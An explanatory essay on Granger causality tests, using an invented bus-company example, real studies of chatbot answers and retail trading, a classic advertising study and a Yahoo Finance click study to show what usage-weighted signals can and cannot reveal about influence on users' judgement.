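# Granger causality and AI influence: what usage-weighted signals can show about users' judgement

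## Information, outcomes and influence

Granger causality is a statistical test of whether past values of one time series help to forecast another. The economist Clive Granger proposed it in 1969, and economists, neuroscientists and others have since used it to study things they could not easily experiment on. Researchers can also apply it to AI systems, by testing whether a record of a chatbot's answers and how many people asked for them helps to forecast what people later believed or did. There is dispute over how much a positive result reveals about whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

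In an invented example, a company builds electric buses. On Monday people ask a popular chatbot 1,000 questions about the company, and 400 of the answers are favourable to it, 300 neutral and 300 unfavourable. On Tuesday they ask 3,000 questions, and 1,800 of the answers are favourable, 900 neutral and 300 unfavourable. Small investors buy and sell equal numbers of the company's shares on Tuesday, but on Wednesday they buy 60,000 and sell 40,000. Three weeks later the company reports its earnings.

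A usage-weighted signal, A, is a series of totals, each found by scoring every answer by its lean (+1 for favourable, 0 for neutral, -1 for unfavourable) and adding up the scores. The total rose from 100 on Monday to 1,500 on Tuesday, partly because the average lean rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and partly because people asked more questions. At Monday's average lean, Tuesday's 3,000 answers would have totalled 300. Aggregate judgement, J, is a measured summary of what many people believe or choose. Here it is the balance of small investors' trading (shares bought minus shares sold, as a fraction of all the shares they traded), which rose from 0 on Tuesday to 0.2 on Wednesday. O is the outcome that the judgement is about, here the earnings. N is the news, or any other common driver that moves both A and J.

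### Three claims

Someone who saw only these figures might conclude any of the following:

- A forecasts O: the answers carried information about the company's earnings.
- A forecasts J: Tuesday's answers helped to predict Wednesday's buying.
- Influence: small investors would have bought a different amount if the answers had been different, or if they had had no chatbot to ask.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, yet each can be true while the other two are false.

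Suppose the chatbot searches the web and its answers draw on order notices from city transport departments, which few investors read. Quarter after quarter, the answers turn favourable before good earnings and unfavourable before bad ones. But most of the people asking are students writing essays on electric transport, who own no shares. The investors trade on patterns in the price chart that are unrelated to orders. In this version, A forecasts O but does not help to forecast J, and it changes nobody's trading.

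Or suppose that on Monday evening a newspaper wrongly reports that a large city is about to order the company's buses. By Tuesday morning the chatbot's answers reflect the report. Small investors read the paper after work on Tuesday and place their orders on Wednesday. They would have placed the same orders if the chatbot had been offline all week. The city never orders the buses, and earnings stay flat. If false reports of this kind appear regularly, A will forecast J rather well, because N reaches A a day before it reaches J.

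A similar case appears in real data. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), in a review of earlier work, describes a comparison between the sentiment of AI assessments and the trades of different investors. Before ChatGPT's launch, that sentiment already aligned with the trades of short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and could not yet have been following ChatGPT. After the launch, it aligned more with the trades of small investors and less with those of short sellers. The review attributes the shift to AI making information easier for small investors to process, which may well be right. The earlier alignment still shows that AI sentiment and trading can match when ChatGPT has had no part in the trades.

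In an example of influence alone, the chatbot gives the same mildly favourable answers about the bus company to the same number of people every day. Some of them buy shares they would otherwise have ignored, so J is higher each day than it would be without the chatbot. But A never changes, so it cannot help anyone tell a day of heavy buying from a quiet one, or a good quarter from a bad one. It therefore forecasts neither J nor O.

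### Series, forecasts and p-values

In these claims, "forecasts" has a definite meaning that depends on a few statistical terms. A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at equal steps, such as J on Monday and J on Tuesday. A lag is the number of steps by which an earlier value precedes the value being forecast. In a forecast of Wednesday's J, Tuesday's A has a lag of 1 and Monday's A has a lag of 2.

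A regression is a formula that estimates one quantity from others, with its multipliers chosen to fit past data as closely as possible. In a regression on past values, the inputs are earlier values of the series. An analyst with 200 days of records might start by estimating J from its own value a day earlier, and arrive at this:

forecast of J = 0.01 + 0.3 × (J yesterday)

J was 0 on Tuesday, so the formula gives 0.01 for Wednesday. The true figure was 0.20. The gap of 0.19 is the forecast error. The analyst then lets the formula use A as well, and gets (keeping the other numbers unchanged for simplicity):

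forecast of J = 0.01 + 0.3 × (J yesterday) + 0.0001 × (A yesterday)

Tuesday's A of 1,500 contributes 0.15, the forecast for Wednesday rises to 0.16, and the error shrinks to 0.04.

A smaller error on one day proves little, so the errors have to shrink over the whole record. Even then, almost any extra column of numbers will reduce them a bit, including a column of dice rolls, because the fitting procedure picks up chance resemblances between that column and J. The analyst therefore needs to know whether A reduced the errors by more than a useless column would.

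The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that yesterday's A adds nothing to the forecast, so its true multiplier is zero. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. With a p-value of 0.03, a useless signal would improve the forecast at least this much in about 3 of every 100 such records. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Granger's test formally compares a forecast without A to a forecast with it in this way.

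A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. Nor does a small p-value mean a large effect, since even a tiny multiplier can produce a small p-value with enough days of data. A more serious mistake in claims about AI is to forget that the null hypothesis concerns only forecasting. It states that A adds nothing to the forecast of J, which is different from stating that the chatbot made no difference to J. In the example of the false newspaper report, an analyst would be right to reject the first statement but wrong to reject the second.

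### Influence as a difference

Influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. J was 0.20 on Wednesday. If it would have been 0.18 without the chatbot, the chatbot's influence that day was 0.02, however favourable its answers were and however well they predicted the buying. Nobody can observe the 0.18, because the chatbot was running on Wednesday, so measuring its influence requires an estimate of that number.

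"Otherwise" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the same chatbot with different answers or no access to the chatbot at all. These two comparisons can give different results. Investors without a chatbot might have searched the web, found the same newspaper report and bought just as many shares, in which case access made no difference. But if the chatbot's answers had included a warning that the report was unconfirmed, many of the same investors might have held back, and then the content of the answers mattered a good deal. A company deciding how its chatbot should handle rumours needs the comparison between answers, while a government considering a ban needs the one about access.

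One way to study the effect of access to an AI is to look at outages. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) compared trading in US shares during 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages with trading in the same shares, at the same time of day, over the five trading days before. Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during the outages, which is fairly direct evidence that access changed how much people traded. The evidence about which way they traded is weaker. The size of the imbalance between buying and selling, which is closer to J in the bus example, did not change detectably, although the imbalance became less steady. The data include no prompts or answers, so they cannot show how different answers would have affected trading.

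Another approach is to compare people who have started using an AI system with people who have not yet started. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used records from a US wealth-management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Investors who adopted it shifted by 7.6 percentage points away from individual stocks and towards index funds, which hold a broad basket of shares. Treating that figure as influence assumes that earlier and later adopters would have changed their holdings in parallel without the assistant. If they would have, this is the kind of influence in the flat-line example, because advice to diversify could have this effect without varying from day to day.

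### A real counterpart to the bus company

*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data much like those in the opening example, but for real companies. The data cover 1.7 million stock-related queries that users sent to one of China's largest generative AI platforms in the first half of 2024. When the combined sentiment of the answers about a company was more favourable, its shares tended to have a higher abnormal return (the return beyond what one would normally expect) that day. The link was stronger when users had reacted positively to the answers.

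Because both measurements come from the same day, they don't show which change came first. A share price may rise in the morning, and the chatbot's answers may be favourable that afternoon because its sources already mention the rise.

Queries became more frequent when companies published results or forecasts, but these increases largely followed media coverage. In an earlier draft under the same title, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) name media coverage as a key correlate of the number of queries, along with a company's size and recent performance. News (N) therefore probably affects the usage counts in A, and it can also move share prices without involving the chatbot.

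In HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, two of the researchers write that they "do not show that GenAI causes stock prices to move". Their co-author Wu Fan goes further in CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, describing the AI as an echo of existing market sentiment with no independent influence on trading. The data do not establish that either, because correlations are too weak to prove influence or rule it out. Wu also acknowledges that users who trust an answer might act on it and together push the price up.

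### Why two recorded series are tempting

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that this count may include some people more than once because they have several accounts or devices. The University of Oxford's summary of a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%.

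Estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely. YouGov found that 14% of Americans who invest without a current adviser say they use AI tools. A Fidelity International survey reported in Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) found 23% among small investors in Britain, and Baldinger cites surveys with results between 54% and 70%. The surveys with the higher results use a looser standard, counting anyone who has used AI to obtain investment information or support a financial decision, so the findings may differ less than they seem to.

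It also matters that many people consult the same few systems. Investors' mistakes partly cancel out when they are independent, as Xiaoxue He notes. A system that gives similar answers to everyone can instead push them all in one direction. ChatGPT accounted for 77% of the traffic to the 60 leading generative AI tools in April 2025. Use has since spread across more products, according to a market report described in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026). Even if ChatGPT loses its lead, a change in one widely used system can still reach many people at once.

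Outsiders can gather the data for a test without much help. Anyone can question a chatbot every day and keep the answers. *AI managed household portfolios* uses stock portfolios collected this way since August 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. AI companies publish some figures on use, and trading records and polls are available for J.

Experiments are much harder to arrange. A researcher needs the operator's cooperation to vary the answers that randomly chosen users of a commercial chatbot receive, and usually needs it even to get detailed records. Ecker and colleagues worked with the Chinese platform, and Baldinger obtained data from a company for which she was an unpaid contractor. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes the same obstacle in research on social media. Only the platforms hold the long-term data on individuals that could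 settle questions of cause, so outsiders have had to work with broad averages that combine very different users. CFG warns that research on generative AI could end up in the same position.

An analyst with daily values of A and J can run Granger's test on a laptop in seconds, without anyone's permission, and the result is already labelled "causality".

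## Granger causality and how the test is computed

Two economic series often move together, and an economist may be unable to tell which drives the other, or whether each drives the other. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed using forecasts to find out. His approach assumes that the future cannot cause the past.

### The 1969 definition

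Let U stand for all the information in the universe up to yesterday, and U − A for all of it except the chatbot signal A. Imagine the best possible forecast of today's J, small investors' trading, from each of these. The variance of a forecast's errors is their average squared size, provided that the forecast is right on average. In Granger's definition, A causes J if

σ²(J | U) < σ²(J | U − A)

where σ²(J | U) is the variance of the errors when the forecaster uses everything in U. In other words, A causes J if the forecast gets worse when the forecaster loses A and nothing else.

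Feedback occurs when A causes J and J also causes A. For example, favourable answers might come a day before extra buying, and heavy buying might lead more people to ask the chatbot about the company the next day. Instantaneous causality occurs when today's A improves the estimate of today's J beyond what past data give. The link that Ecker and colleagues found between the sentiment of answers and share returns on the same day could at most be instantaneous causality. Granger suspected that much apparent instantaneous causality would disappear if people recorded economic data more often.

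Whether A counts as a cause depends on what U contains. In the example of the false newspaper report, U contains the newspaper. Someone forecasting Wednesday's trading from U − A would already know about the report, so A would add nothing and would not count as a cause. But if the definition is taken literally, U also contains the chatbot's logs, from which anyone could recompute A. Removing A would then remove no information, so A could never count as a cause of anything. By 1980 Granger had added an assumption that the information contains no such duplicates, according to Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*.

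### A short list in place of the universe

Granger called the use of U "completely unreal". For practical work he replaced it with a specified set of series, D, which he assumed contained everything relevant. He also considered only linear forecasts, which are weighted sums of past values like the formulas for the bus company, and only stationary series, whose behaviour does not change over time. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

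In the simplest case, D contains only A and J. Then A causes J if the past of both series forecasts J better than the past of J alone. This comparison omits the newspaper, and Granger warned that "spurious causality" could arise if D lacked a third series that was driving both A and J.

The econometrician David Hendry thinks this substitution produces a different concept, which he calls "empirical" to distinguish it from the original. In *Granger Causality*, Hendry (2017) objects to studies that report a cause because past values of one series are statistically significant when added to a model of another. Such a finding shows that the added series was relevant in that dataset, among the series the analyst included. It could reveal a cause only if the set of included series were complete, which nobody could ever know.

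A signal may be significant only because it resembles an unrecorded series, and bad measurement or missing variables can hide a real link. Links can also change over time. Hendry notes that under the gold standard, movements of money between countries determined their interest rates, but with floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect the movements of money. A test needs a long record, which may well span such a change.

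Hendry still finds the concept central to his field, and lists ten areas of statistical modelling where it matters whether one series helps to forecast another. One is forecasting under an assumed future, such as predicting what small investors will do over the next month if A stays at its present level. The forecast is sound only if J does not Granger-cause A. If Monday's buying brings more questions on Tuesday, A will not stay at its assumed level and the forecast will be wrong. A central bank that plans a sequence of interest-rate changes has the same problem if the economy's response will alter its plans. The concept also helps an analyst decide what to leave out of a model. If A does not improve the forecast of J, the analyst may be able to model J without modelling the chatbot.

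### Two regressions and an F-statistic

Suppose an analyst has A and J for 252 trading days, about a year, and decides to use two lags of each. The first two days can serve only as past values, which leaves 250 days to forecast. The restricted regression uses only J's own past:

J(t) = c + a₁J(t−1) + a₂J(t−2) + error

The unrestricted regression adds the past of A:

J(t) = c + a₁J(t−1) + a₂J(t−2) + b₁A(t−1) + b₂A(t−2) + error

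J(t) is the value on day t, and J(t−1) is the value a day earlier. Each regression has its own fitted values of c and the multipliers, so a₁ will usually differ a little between regressions. Under the null hypothesis, b₁ and b₂ are both zero.

For each regression, the analyst squares the 250 errors and adds them up to get the residual sum of squares, RSS. The sum can only fall or stay the same when A comes in, because the procedure could always set b₁ and b₂ to zero. To judge whether it fell by more than chance would explain, the analyst computes

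F = ((RSS_r − RSS_u) / q) / (RSS_u / (T − k))

where RSS_r belongs to the restricted regression and RSS_u to the unrestricted one, q is the number of multipliers under test (2), T is the number of usable observations (250), and k is the number of fitted values in the unrestricted regression (5, counting c).

If RSS_r is 100 and RSS_u is 96, then

F = ((100 − 96) / 2) / (96 / 245) = 2 / 0.392 ≈ 5.1

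The 0.392 is roughly the average squared error per day. Adding a column of dice rolls to the regression would lower the sum of squared errors by about that much on average, so adding two would lower it by about 0.8. The two lags of A lowered it by 4, about five times as much.

A computer turns F into a p-value, but with two multipliers under test the analyst can do it on a calculator. Under the standard assumptions,

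p = (RSS_u / RSS_r)^((T − k) / 2) = 0.96^122.5 ≈ 0.007

The p-value is well below 0.05, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports that A Granger-causes J. To look for feedback, the analyst swaps the two series and runs the test again.

Statistical software does all this in one step. The EViews manual page *Granger Causality* describes a command that runs the regressions for every pair in a group of series once the user has chosen the number of lags. According to the manual, a positive result means that one series tends to come first and carries information about the other, which is not enough to establish a cause in the everyday sense.

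### Significance and size

A lowered the squared error by only 4%, even though the p-value was 0.007. The typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error, fell by 2%. If the analyst recorded J in tenths, so that a balance of 0.2 counts as 2, the forecasts typically missed by 0.063 without A and by 0.062 with it. Few people who needed to predict what small investors would do the next day would find that improvement very useful.

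With 65 usable days instead of 250, the same 4% reduction would give a p-value of 0.29, and the analyst would report no Granger causality. With 1,000 days, it would give a p-value below two in a billion, and a reduction of only 0.6% would be enough to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. An AI company with minute-by-minute logs could probably find that its answers Granger-cause a great many things, most of them too weakly to matter.

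F also doesn't show whether favourable answers precede buying or selling. For that, the analyst has to look at the multipliers b₁ and b₂, which may have opposite signs. A published claim about a chatbot is much easier to judge if it includes these multipliers and the reduction in error along with the p-value.

### Adding the news

A two-series test uses only the past of A and J. A conditional test includes other series in both regressions. For example, the analyst might add two lags of a news index, N, to both the restricted and unrestricted regressions, then test b₁ and b₂ as before. The test is now whether the past of A improves a forecast of J that already uses the past of J and N.

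This can reverse the result. Suppose the two lags of N lower the restricted sum from 100 to 90, and adding A lowers it only to 89.6. With seven fitted values now, F is about 0.5 and p is about 0.58. The analyst would report that A Granger-causes J in the two-series test but not in the test that conditions on N. Both statements would be correct, since each is relative to the series included in its test.

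In one of the best-known uses of the method, economists initially took two-series tests to show that changes in the money supply come before changes in national income. According to Kilian and Lütkepohl, as quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), this finding weakened when economists included more variables and depended heavily on how they removed trends. A missing third variable can also conceal Granger causality as well as create it, according to the same account. Many macroeconomists gave up on the tests and instead studied the effects of unexpected changes in the money supply, hoping that these came from outside the system.

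Conditional tests also fall short of Granger's ideal, a forecast made from all the information in the universe. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) calls that ideal unattainable in practice, so every real test is conditional on the information the analyst included. In most applications, analysts have included very little. Shojaie and Fox (2021), reviewing the method half a century after its introduction, write that limited computational tools had mostly confined it to simple models of two series.

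### Forecasts of data the model has not seen

Another weakness of the F-test above is that it is an in-sample comparison. The analyst used the same 250 days to choose the multipliers and to measure the errors, so the "forecasts" describe a year that was already over. In an out-of-sample comparison, the analyst might fit both regressions to the first 190 days and then, without changing the multipliers, see which one forecasts the last 60 days better.

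Granger preferred the out-of-sample version and used it to study whether persuasion changes a whole population's behaviour. Advertising tends to rise and fall with the economy. Adverts may make people spend more, but many firms set their advertising budgets according to their sales or profits, so changes in consumer spending may come first. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) tried to determine whether advertising drives consumer spending or follows it.

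The researchers used US figures for national advertising in major media and consumer spending on goods, both per person, for the 80 quarters from 1956 to 1975. Annual figures would have been too coarse, because earlier research had found that at least 95% of the sales response to advertising comes within a year. They built their models on the first 60 quarters and kept the last 20 for testing.

They began by forecasting each series from its own past and keeping the errors, which are the part of each series that its history does not explain. They then looked for correlations between the two sets of errors at different lags, and used any they found as hints for building models of the original series, with and without the past of the other one. Finally, they used these models to forecast each quarter from 1971 to 1975 from the quarters before it.

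The strongest correlation, about 0.5, was between advertising and consumption in the same quarter. It would look the same whichever came first, so it could not establish a direction. The table shows how much the forecasts changed when the researchers added past values of the other series.

| Forecast of | Added series | Error variance, 1956–70 (fitted) | Mean squared error, 1971–75 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
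| Consumption | Advertising, trial model | −13% | +11% |
| Consumption | Advertising, final model | −2% | −5% |
| Advertising | Consumption, final model | −8% | −26% |

The trial model illustrates why Ashley and colleagues did not trust in-sample fit. It used advertising from three, four and five quarters earlier, a pattern they already found hard to explain. It fitted the first 60 quarters noticeably better than a model without advertising, but forecast the next 20 noticeably worse. Anyone who tries many lags and formulas on one data set will find some that fit its chance patterns. As they point out, a better fit shows only that someone who had known the fitted coefficients at the start could have used them to forecast better.

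Testing significance also required a different method, because the errors of two models that forecast the same quarter tend to be alike. For each quarter, the method takes the difference between the two errors, e₁ − e₂, and their sum, e₁ + e₂. The product of the two is e₁² − e₂², which is how much the larger model reduced the squared error in that quarter. Regressing the differences on the sums therefore compares the models. The constant in that regression reflects a gap in the models' average errors, and the slope reflects a gap in how widely the errors vary.

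For forecasts of advertising, both numbers favoured the model that included consumption. F was 1.86, with 18 in place of T − k, giving a p-value of 0.184. Because both numbers were positive and F does not depend on their signs, the researchers halved this and reported a p-value below 0.092. They called this "hardly overwhelming evidence", and it would fail the usual threshold of 0.05. In the other direction, adding advertising made the errors in forecasts of consumption slightly less variable but larger on average, and the researchers did not count the 5% reduction as an improvement. They concluded that consumption probably causes advertising, in Granger's sense, and found no significant evidence of the reverse.

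The result does not show that advertising fails to persuade. If a campaign raised sales within weeks and the effect then wore off, it would appear only in the same-quarter correlation. The researchers thought such a brief effect implausible, but their data could not rule it out. They also acknowledged that the method was badly suited to detecting very slow effects, such as a gradual change in a country's culture. Adverts could also persuade buyers to switch brands without changing total spending.

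Persuasion also may not show up as a positive multiplier. In the final model of consumption, more advertising in one quarter was associated with slightly lower spending in the next. The researchers at first thought this made no economic sense. The economist Christopher Sims then pointed out that advertising might lead people to buy a car or a refrigerator sooner than planned, leaving them with less to buy later.

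The study is still a strong reason to be cautious about usage-weighted signals. Advertising budgets respond to what people are already buying, and the number of questions about a company may too, since people who have just bought its shares have a reason to ask about it. An analyst who tests only whether A Granger-causes J would miss this effect.

### Granger's later view of the test

In his 2003 Nobel lecture, Granger recalled that he arrived at the definition after reading a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and said its advantage was that people could apply it to data. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) recount this in *Clive Granger* and attribute the definition's popularity to the same advantage. They add that Granger was disappointed by how most researchers applied it. He had meant it as an exercise in out-of-sample forecasting, as in the advertising study, but they used it mainly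 for in-sample tests.

Granger defended his use of the word "cause". Maziarz reports that in 1980 Granger compared himself to a lecturer who gives a familiar mathematical symbol an unfamiliar meaning, which may annoy the students but is not a logical mistake. But for the version that uses only a few series, he adopted the philosopher Patrick Suppes's more cautious term "prima facie" cause, meaning a cause at first sight. In a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word “cause” means*, Granger and his co-author Paul Newbold suggest that "temporally related" might be a better term. The economist William Schwert preferred "incremental predictability", a clumsy but exact description of what the F-test measures.

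The choice of word matters most when somebody wants to act on a result. Even if the money supply Granger-causes national income, a central bank may not be able to raise income by creating more money. As Hendry points out, a policy analysis is reliable only if the policy change leaves the earlier relationship between the two series intact, which a test on past data cannot guarantee.

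## Attention-weighted signals and the Yahoo Finance click study

To run Granger's test on news or on a chatbot's answers, analysts first have to turn the text into one number per period. The easiest way is to score each item by its lean and count every item equally. According to *A Framework for Measuring How News Topics Drive Stock Movement* (2025), many studies of financial news average the scores of all the day's articles about a company. This gives a minor product update the same weight as a profit warning.

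An attention-weighted signal gives more weight to the items that more people looked at:

A(t) = w₁(t) × s₁ + w₂(t) × s₂ + … + wₙ(t) × sₙ

Here sᵢ is the lean of item i, and wᵢ(t) is the attention it received in period t, measured in clicks, views or followers. If every weight is 1, the formula adds up the leans. The bus company's signal has the same form, since an answer the chatbot gives to 400 people has a weight of 400.

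Weights of this kind seemed to make a large difference in a study of the financial news site Yahoo Finance. In *Coupling News Sentiment with Web Browsing Data Improves Prediction*, Ranco, Bordino and colleagues (2016) found that headline sentiment alone almost never helped to forecast hourly changes in share prices. Weighting the headlines by clicks improved the forecasts for about half of the companies.

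### Headlines, clicks and prices

Yahoo supplied a log of the articles on the site and the clicks on each one, recorded to the minute. The researchers picked the 100 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, that had the most articles, and followed them for a year spanning 2012 and 2013. They used only trading hours and divided each trading day into six periods of 65 minutes, which they call hourly. This gives about 1,500 periods for each company.

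To judge whether an article was positive or negative, they ran its headline through SentiStrength, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms, to which they added financial terms. A headline with more positive than negative words scored +1, one with more negative words scored −1, and the rest scored 0. They ignored the text of the articles, partly because the log did not always include it.

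Readers' attention was spread very unevenly across articles. Roughly one in ten articles with at least 1,000 clicks had at least 10,000. Interest in an article typically faded over an hour or two, but it lasted longer for the most popular ones.

The unweighted signal, S, counts each headline in the period when it appeared:

S(t) = sum of sᵢ over the articles that appeared in period t

For the weighted signal, the researchers multiplied each article's lean by its clicks in the period, cᵢ(t), and added up the results. The sum, here called B, includes older articles if people were still clicking on them:

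B(t) = sum of cᵢ(t) × sᵢ over all articles about the company

They then kept only the sign of B and multiplied it by the company's total clicks, C:

WS(t) = sign(B(t)) × C(t)

The sign is +1 if B is positive, −1 if B is negative and 0 if B is zero. C includes clicks on neutral articles. The researchers also adjusted C for the time of day, because people click less at lunchtime and a regular daily pattern can produce spurious Granger causality.

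Suppose that two favourable articles, one unfavourable and one neutral, all about the bus company, appear at the start of an hour, and no others appear for the next two hours. The table leaves out the adjustment for time of day.

| Hour | Clicks on favourable articles | Clicks on unfavourable article | Clicks on neutral article | S | B | WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 450 | 400 | +1 | −300 | −1,000 |
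| 2 | 30 | 300 | 170 | 0 | −270 | −500 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 145 | 0 | +5 | +200 |

In hour 1, S is mildly favourable because there are more favourable headlines, while WS is strongly unfavourable because the bad news got more clicks. In hour 3, a lead of five clicks makes WS +200, the same value it would have if all 200 clicks had gone to the favourable articles. Ranco and colleagues describe WS as an average of sentiment weighted by clicks, but the last step of the formula discards the size of the balance between good and bad news and keeps only its direction.

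### Results for the 100 companies

For each company, the researchers ran Granger's test between these signals and three market series: returns (R, the change in share price), trading volume (V, the number of shares traded) and volatility (the size of the price change, whatever its direction). They counted the companies with a p-value below 0.05. For the hourly data they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to guard against chance findings. With 100 companies, the p-value must then be below 0.0005.

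| Granger's test | Hourly | Hourly, corrected | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (S) → returns | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Click-weighted headlines (WS) → returns | 53 | 49 | 37 |
| Returns → headlines (S) | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Returns → click-weighted headlines (WS) | 19 | 5 | 11 |
| Trading volume → clicks (C) | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| Clicks (C) → trading volume | 65 | 52 | 52 |
| Volatility → clicks (C) | 96 | 77 | 16 |
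| Clicks (C) → volatility | 69 | 60 | 52 |

A useless signal would pass the uncorrected test for about five companies in 100, so the hourly result for S is no better than chance. WS predicted returns for 53 companies, and 49 of those results remained significant after the correction. Returns predicted WS for 19 companies, and 5 of those results remained significant. S did somewhat better in the daily data, in line with earlier research that found weak effects of news sentiment from one day to the next. WS passed the daily test for twice as many companies as S.

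Trading volume predicted clicks for every company. The researchers think people visited the site partly in response to unusual market activity. They add that the counts for clicks, volume and volatility may be high in both directions because busy hours tend to follow busy hours in all three series.

### The wisdom-of-the-crowd explanation

Ranco and colleagues interpret the hourly results as a "wisdom-of-the-crowd" effect. A company may get several favourable but trivial articles in a day and a single unfavourable one that matters. If every headline counts equally, the signal has the wrong sign. Readers recognise the important or surprising article and click on it, so a forecaster with the click data can rely on their judgement. The researchers suggest that the same approach could help in many other fields where people face too much information.

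This explanation is reasonable and fits the gap between 4 companies and 53. The drop from 19 to 5 in the reverse direction is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that WS merely follows prices. If people rush to the site after any large price change, up or down, their clicks will increase the size of WS without pushing it consistently in one direction. A test from returns to WS could easily miss this reaction, but it would show up in the test from volatility to clicks, which 96 companies passed.

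The comparison between S and WS also has a basic problem, because adding clicks changed the signal's timing as well as its weights. Ranco and colleagues do not address this.

### Timing and the missing control

S counts an article once, in the hour it appears, while WS counts it in every hour somebody clicks on it. In the table above, S is zero after the first hour even though people are still reading the news. WS might therefore forecast better simply because articles stay in it longer, even if readers can't pick out the ones that matter.

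S and WS may differ most on overnight news. US companies usually report their earnings before the market opens or after it closes. Because the researchers left out everything that happened outside trading hours, S apparently omits headlines about these reports. WS includes them once people click on them during the trading day.

A suitable control would give every article the same weight but spread it over the same hours:

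E(t) = sum of sᵢ over all articles with at least one click in period t

In the example, E is +1 in all three hours, as long as both favourable articles still get some clicks. To match the size of WS as well, an analyst could multiply the sign of E by total clicks, which gives +1,000, +500 and +200. This control has the same timing and total clicks as WS, and differs from it only in hours when the weights change the sign, such as the first two.

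If the control predicted returns for only a handful of companies, there would be much better evidence that readers were choosing the right articles. If it worked for about 50, readers' choices between good and bad news would have added very little. Clicks could still help identify the hours when something important was happening, but that is a different skill from choosing the right articles. The control would be hard for outsiders to run, because the researchers published click totals for each company but could not share Yahoo's log.

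Total clicks also need a separate test. The researchers state that browsing activity alone has little or no power to predict price changes, but none of the eight relationships they report is from clicks to returns.

### Fit, forecasts and busy hours

The published paper describes the analysis as "in-sample", so the researchers did not test the signal on new data. The abstract of an earlier version, *Coupling news sentiment with web browsing data predicts intra-day stock prices* (2014), lacks that qualification, and its title uses "predicts" where the published title uses "improves prediction". As in the advertising study by Ashley and colleagues, a good in-sample fit may not lead to accurate forecasts later.

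The paper does not report how much WS reduced the forecast errors or how many lags the tests used. If they used two lags, reducing the squared error by about 1% would have been enough to pass even the corrected threshold. That improvement in hourly forecasts could still be valuable to a trading firm, at least before costs. Finding it for dozens of the most closely followed companies in the United States would be surprising, which is a good reason to want forecasts of a later period.

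The p-values may also be too small. An ordinary F-test assumes that the errors are about equally large in every period, but clicks predicted volatility for 69 of the companies. Large values of WS therefore tend to come before large price changes, even when WS doesn't help predict their direction. A few chance matches in busy hours can then strongly affect the regression.

Suppose one hour in ten has ten times as many clicks as the others, prices move twice as much in the hour after it, and a coin toss decides the sign of the signal. With one lag and a long record, this useless signal would pass the 0.05 threshold about 25% of the time instead of 5%, and the corrected threshold about 4% of the time instead of 0.05%. S would be less vulnerable because it does not grow with the number of clicks. These invented figures are not extreme enough to explain 49 companies out of 100 passing, but real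 clicks were very uneven. Some versions of the test allow for errors of changing size, but the paper mentions none.

A change between the two versions of the paper suggests that extreme hours did matter, at least for a related measurement. In 2014 the researchers found a significant correlation between WS and returns in the same hour for 13 companies. In the published paper they used ranks instead of raw values, which limits the effect of extreme hours, and the number fell to 4. None of the 4 remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. Using ranks, they also found links between clicks and volume and between clicks and volatility in more companies than before. The Granger test results were identical in both versions.

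The missing correlation within the hour is also odd because prices of large companies usually respond quickly to news. If WS identifies the news that matters, it should match the price change in the hour when people read that news. The price may move before most people click and then continue in the same direction later. But the paper does not report the multipliers, so a reader cannot tell whether favourable values of WS came before rises or falls.

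### One market, many companies

The tests for the 100 companies are also not independent of one another, because the companies share a market and some of the same news. When investors worry about the economy, most share prices fall together, and the returns in this study include those common movements. An article that mentions both Apple and Google can contribute the same clicks to both companies' signals.

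If the tests were independent and WS were useless, about five companies would pass at the 0.05 level, and more than a dozen would be very unlikely. With related tests, the average is still five, but the number can vary much more, because a chance match between market-wide news and market-wide price changes would look like the same discovery in many companies. Most years might produce almost no false positives, while an unlucky year produces dozens.

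The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests are related. If the individual p-values were sound, the chance of any false positive among the 100 companies would be at most 5%, so common market movements alone do not account for the 49 significant results. But because of those movements, the results amount to far fewer than 49 separate confirmations. The analysis would be more informative if it measured each company's return relative to the market and used at least one more year of data.

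### When attention moves prices

Even if the forecasts are real, readers may not have been good judges of the news, because their attention could have moved the price. Lawrence, Ryans and colleagues (2018), in *Earnings announcement promotions*, tested this on Yahoo Finance. They took a random sample of companies that were announcing earnings and promoted articles about them to 1% of the site's users. The promoted companies had higher abnormal returns that day, and the effect was stronger for less visible companies. Random selection makes this better evidence of cause than any of the tests on clicks. Engelberg (2018), in *Discussion of “earnings announcement promotions”*, stresses that the effect of media coverage is hard to separate from other explanations, and suggests changes to the study that could help show which theory of attention best fits the results.

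The effect was also stronger when the earnings news was bad, which is a problem for WS. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that small investors buy shares that catch their attention. If so, extra clicks on a negative article may lead to more buying, even though those clicks make WS more negative.

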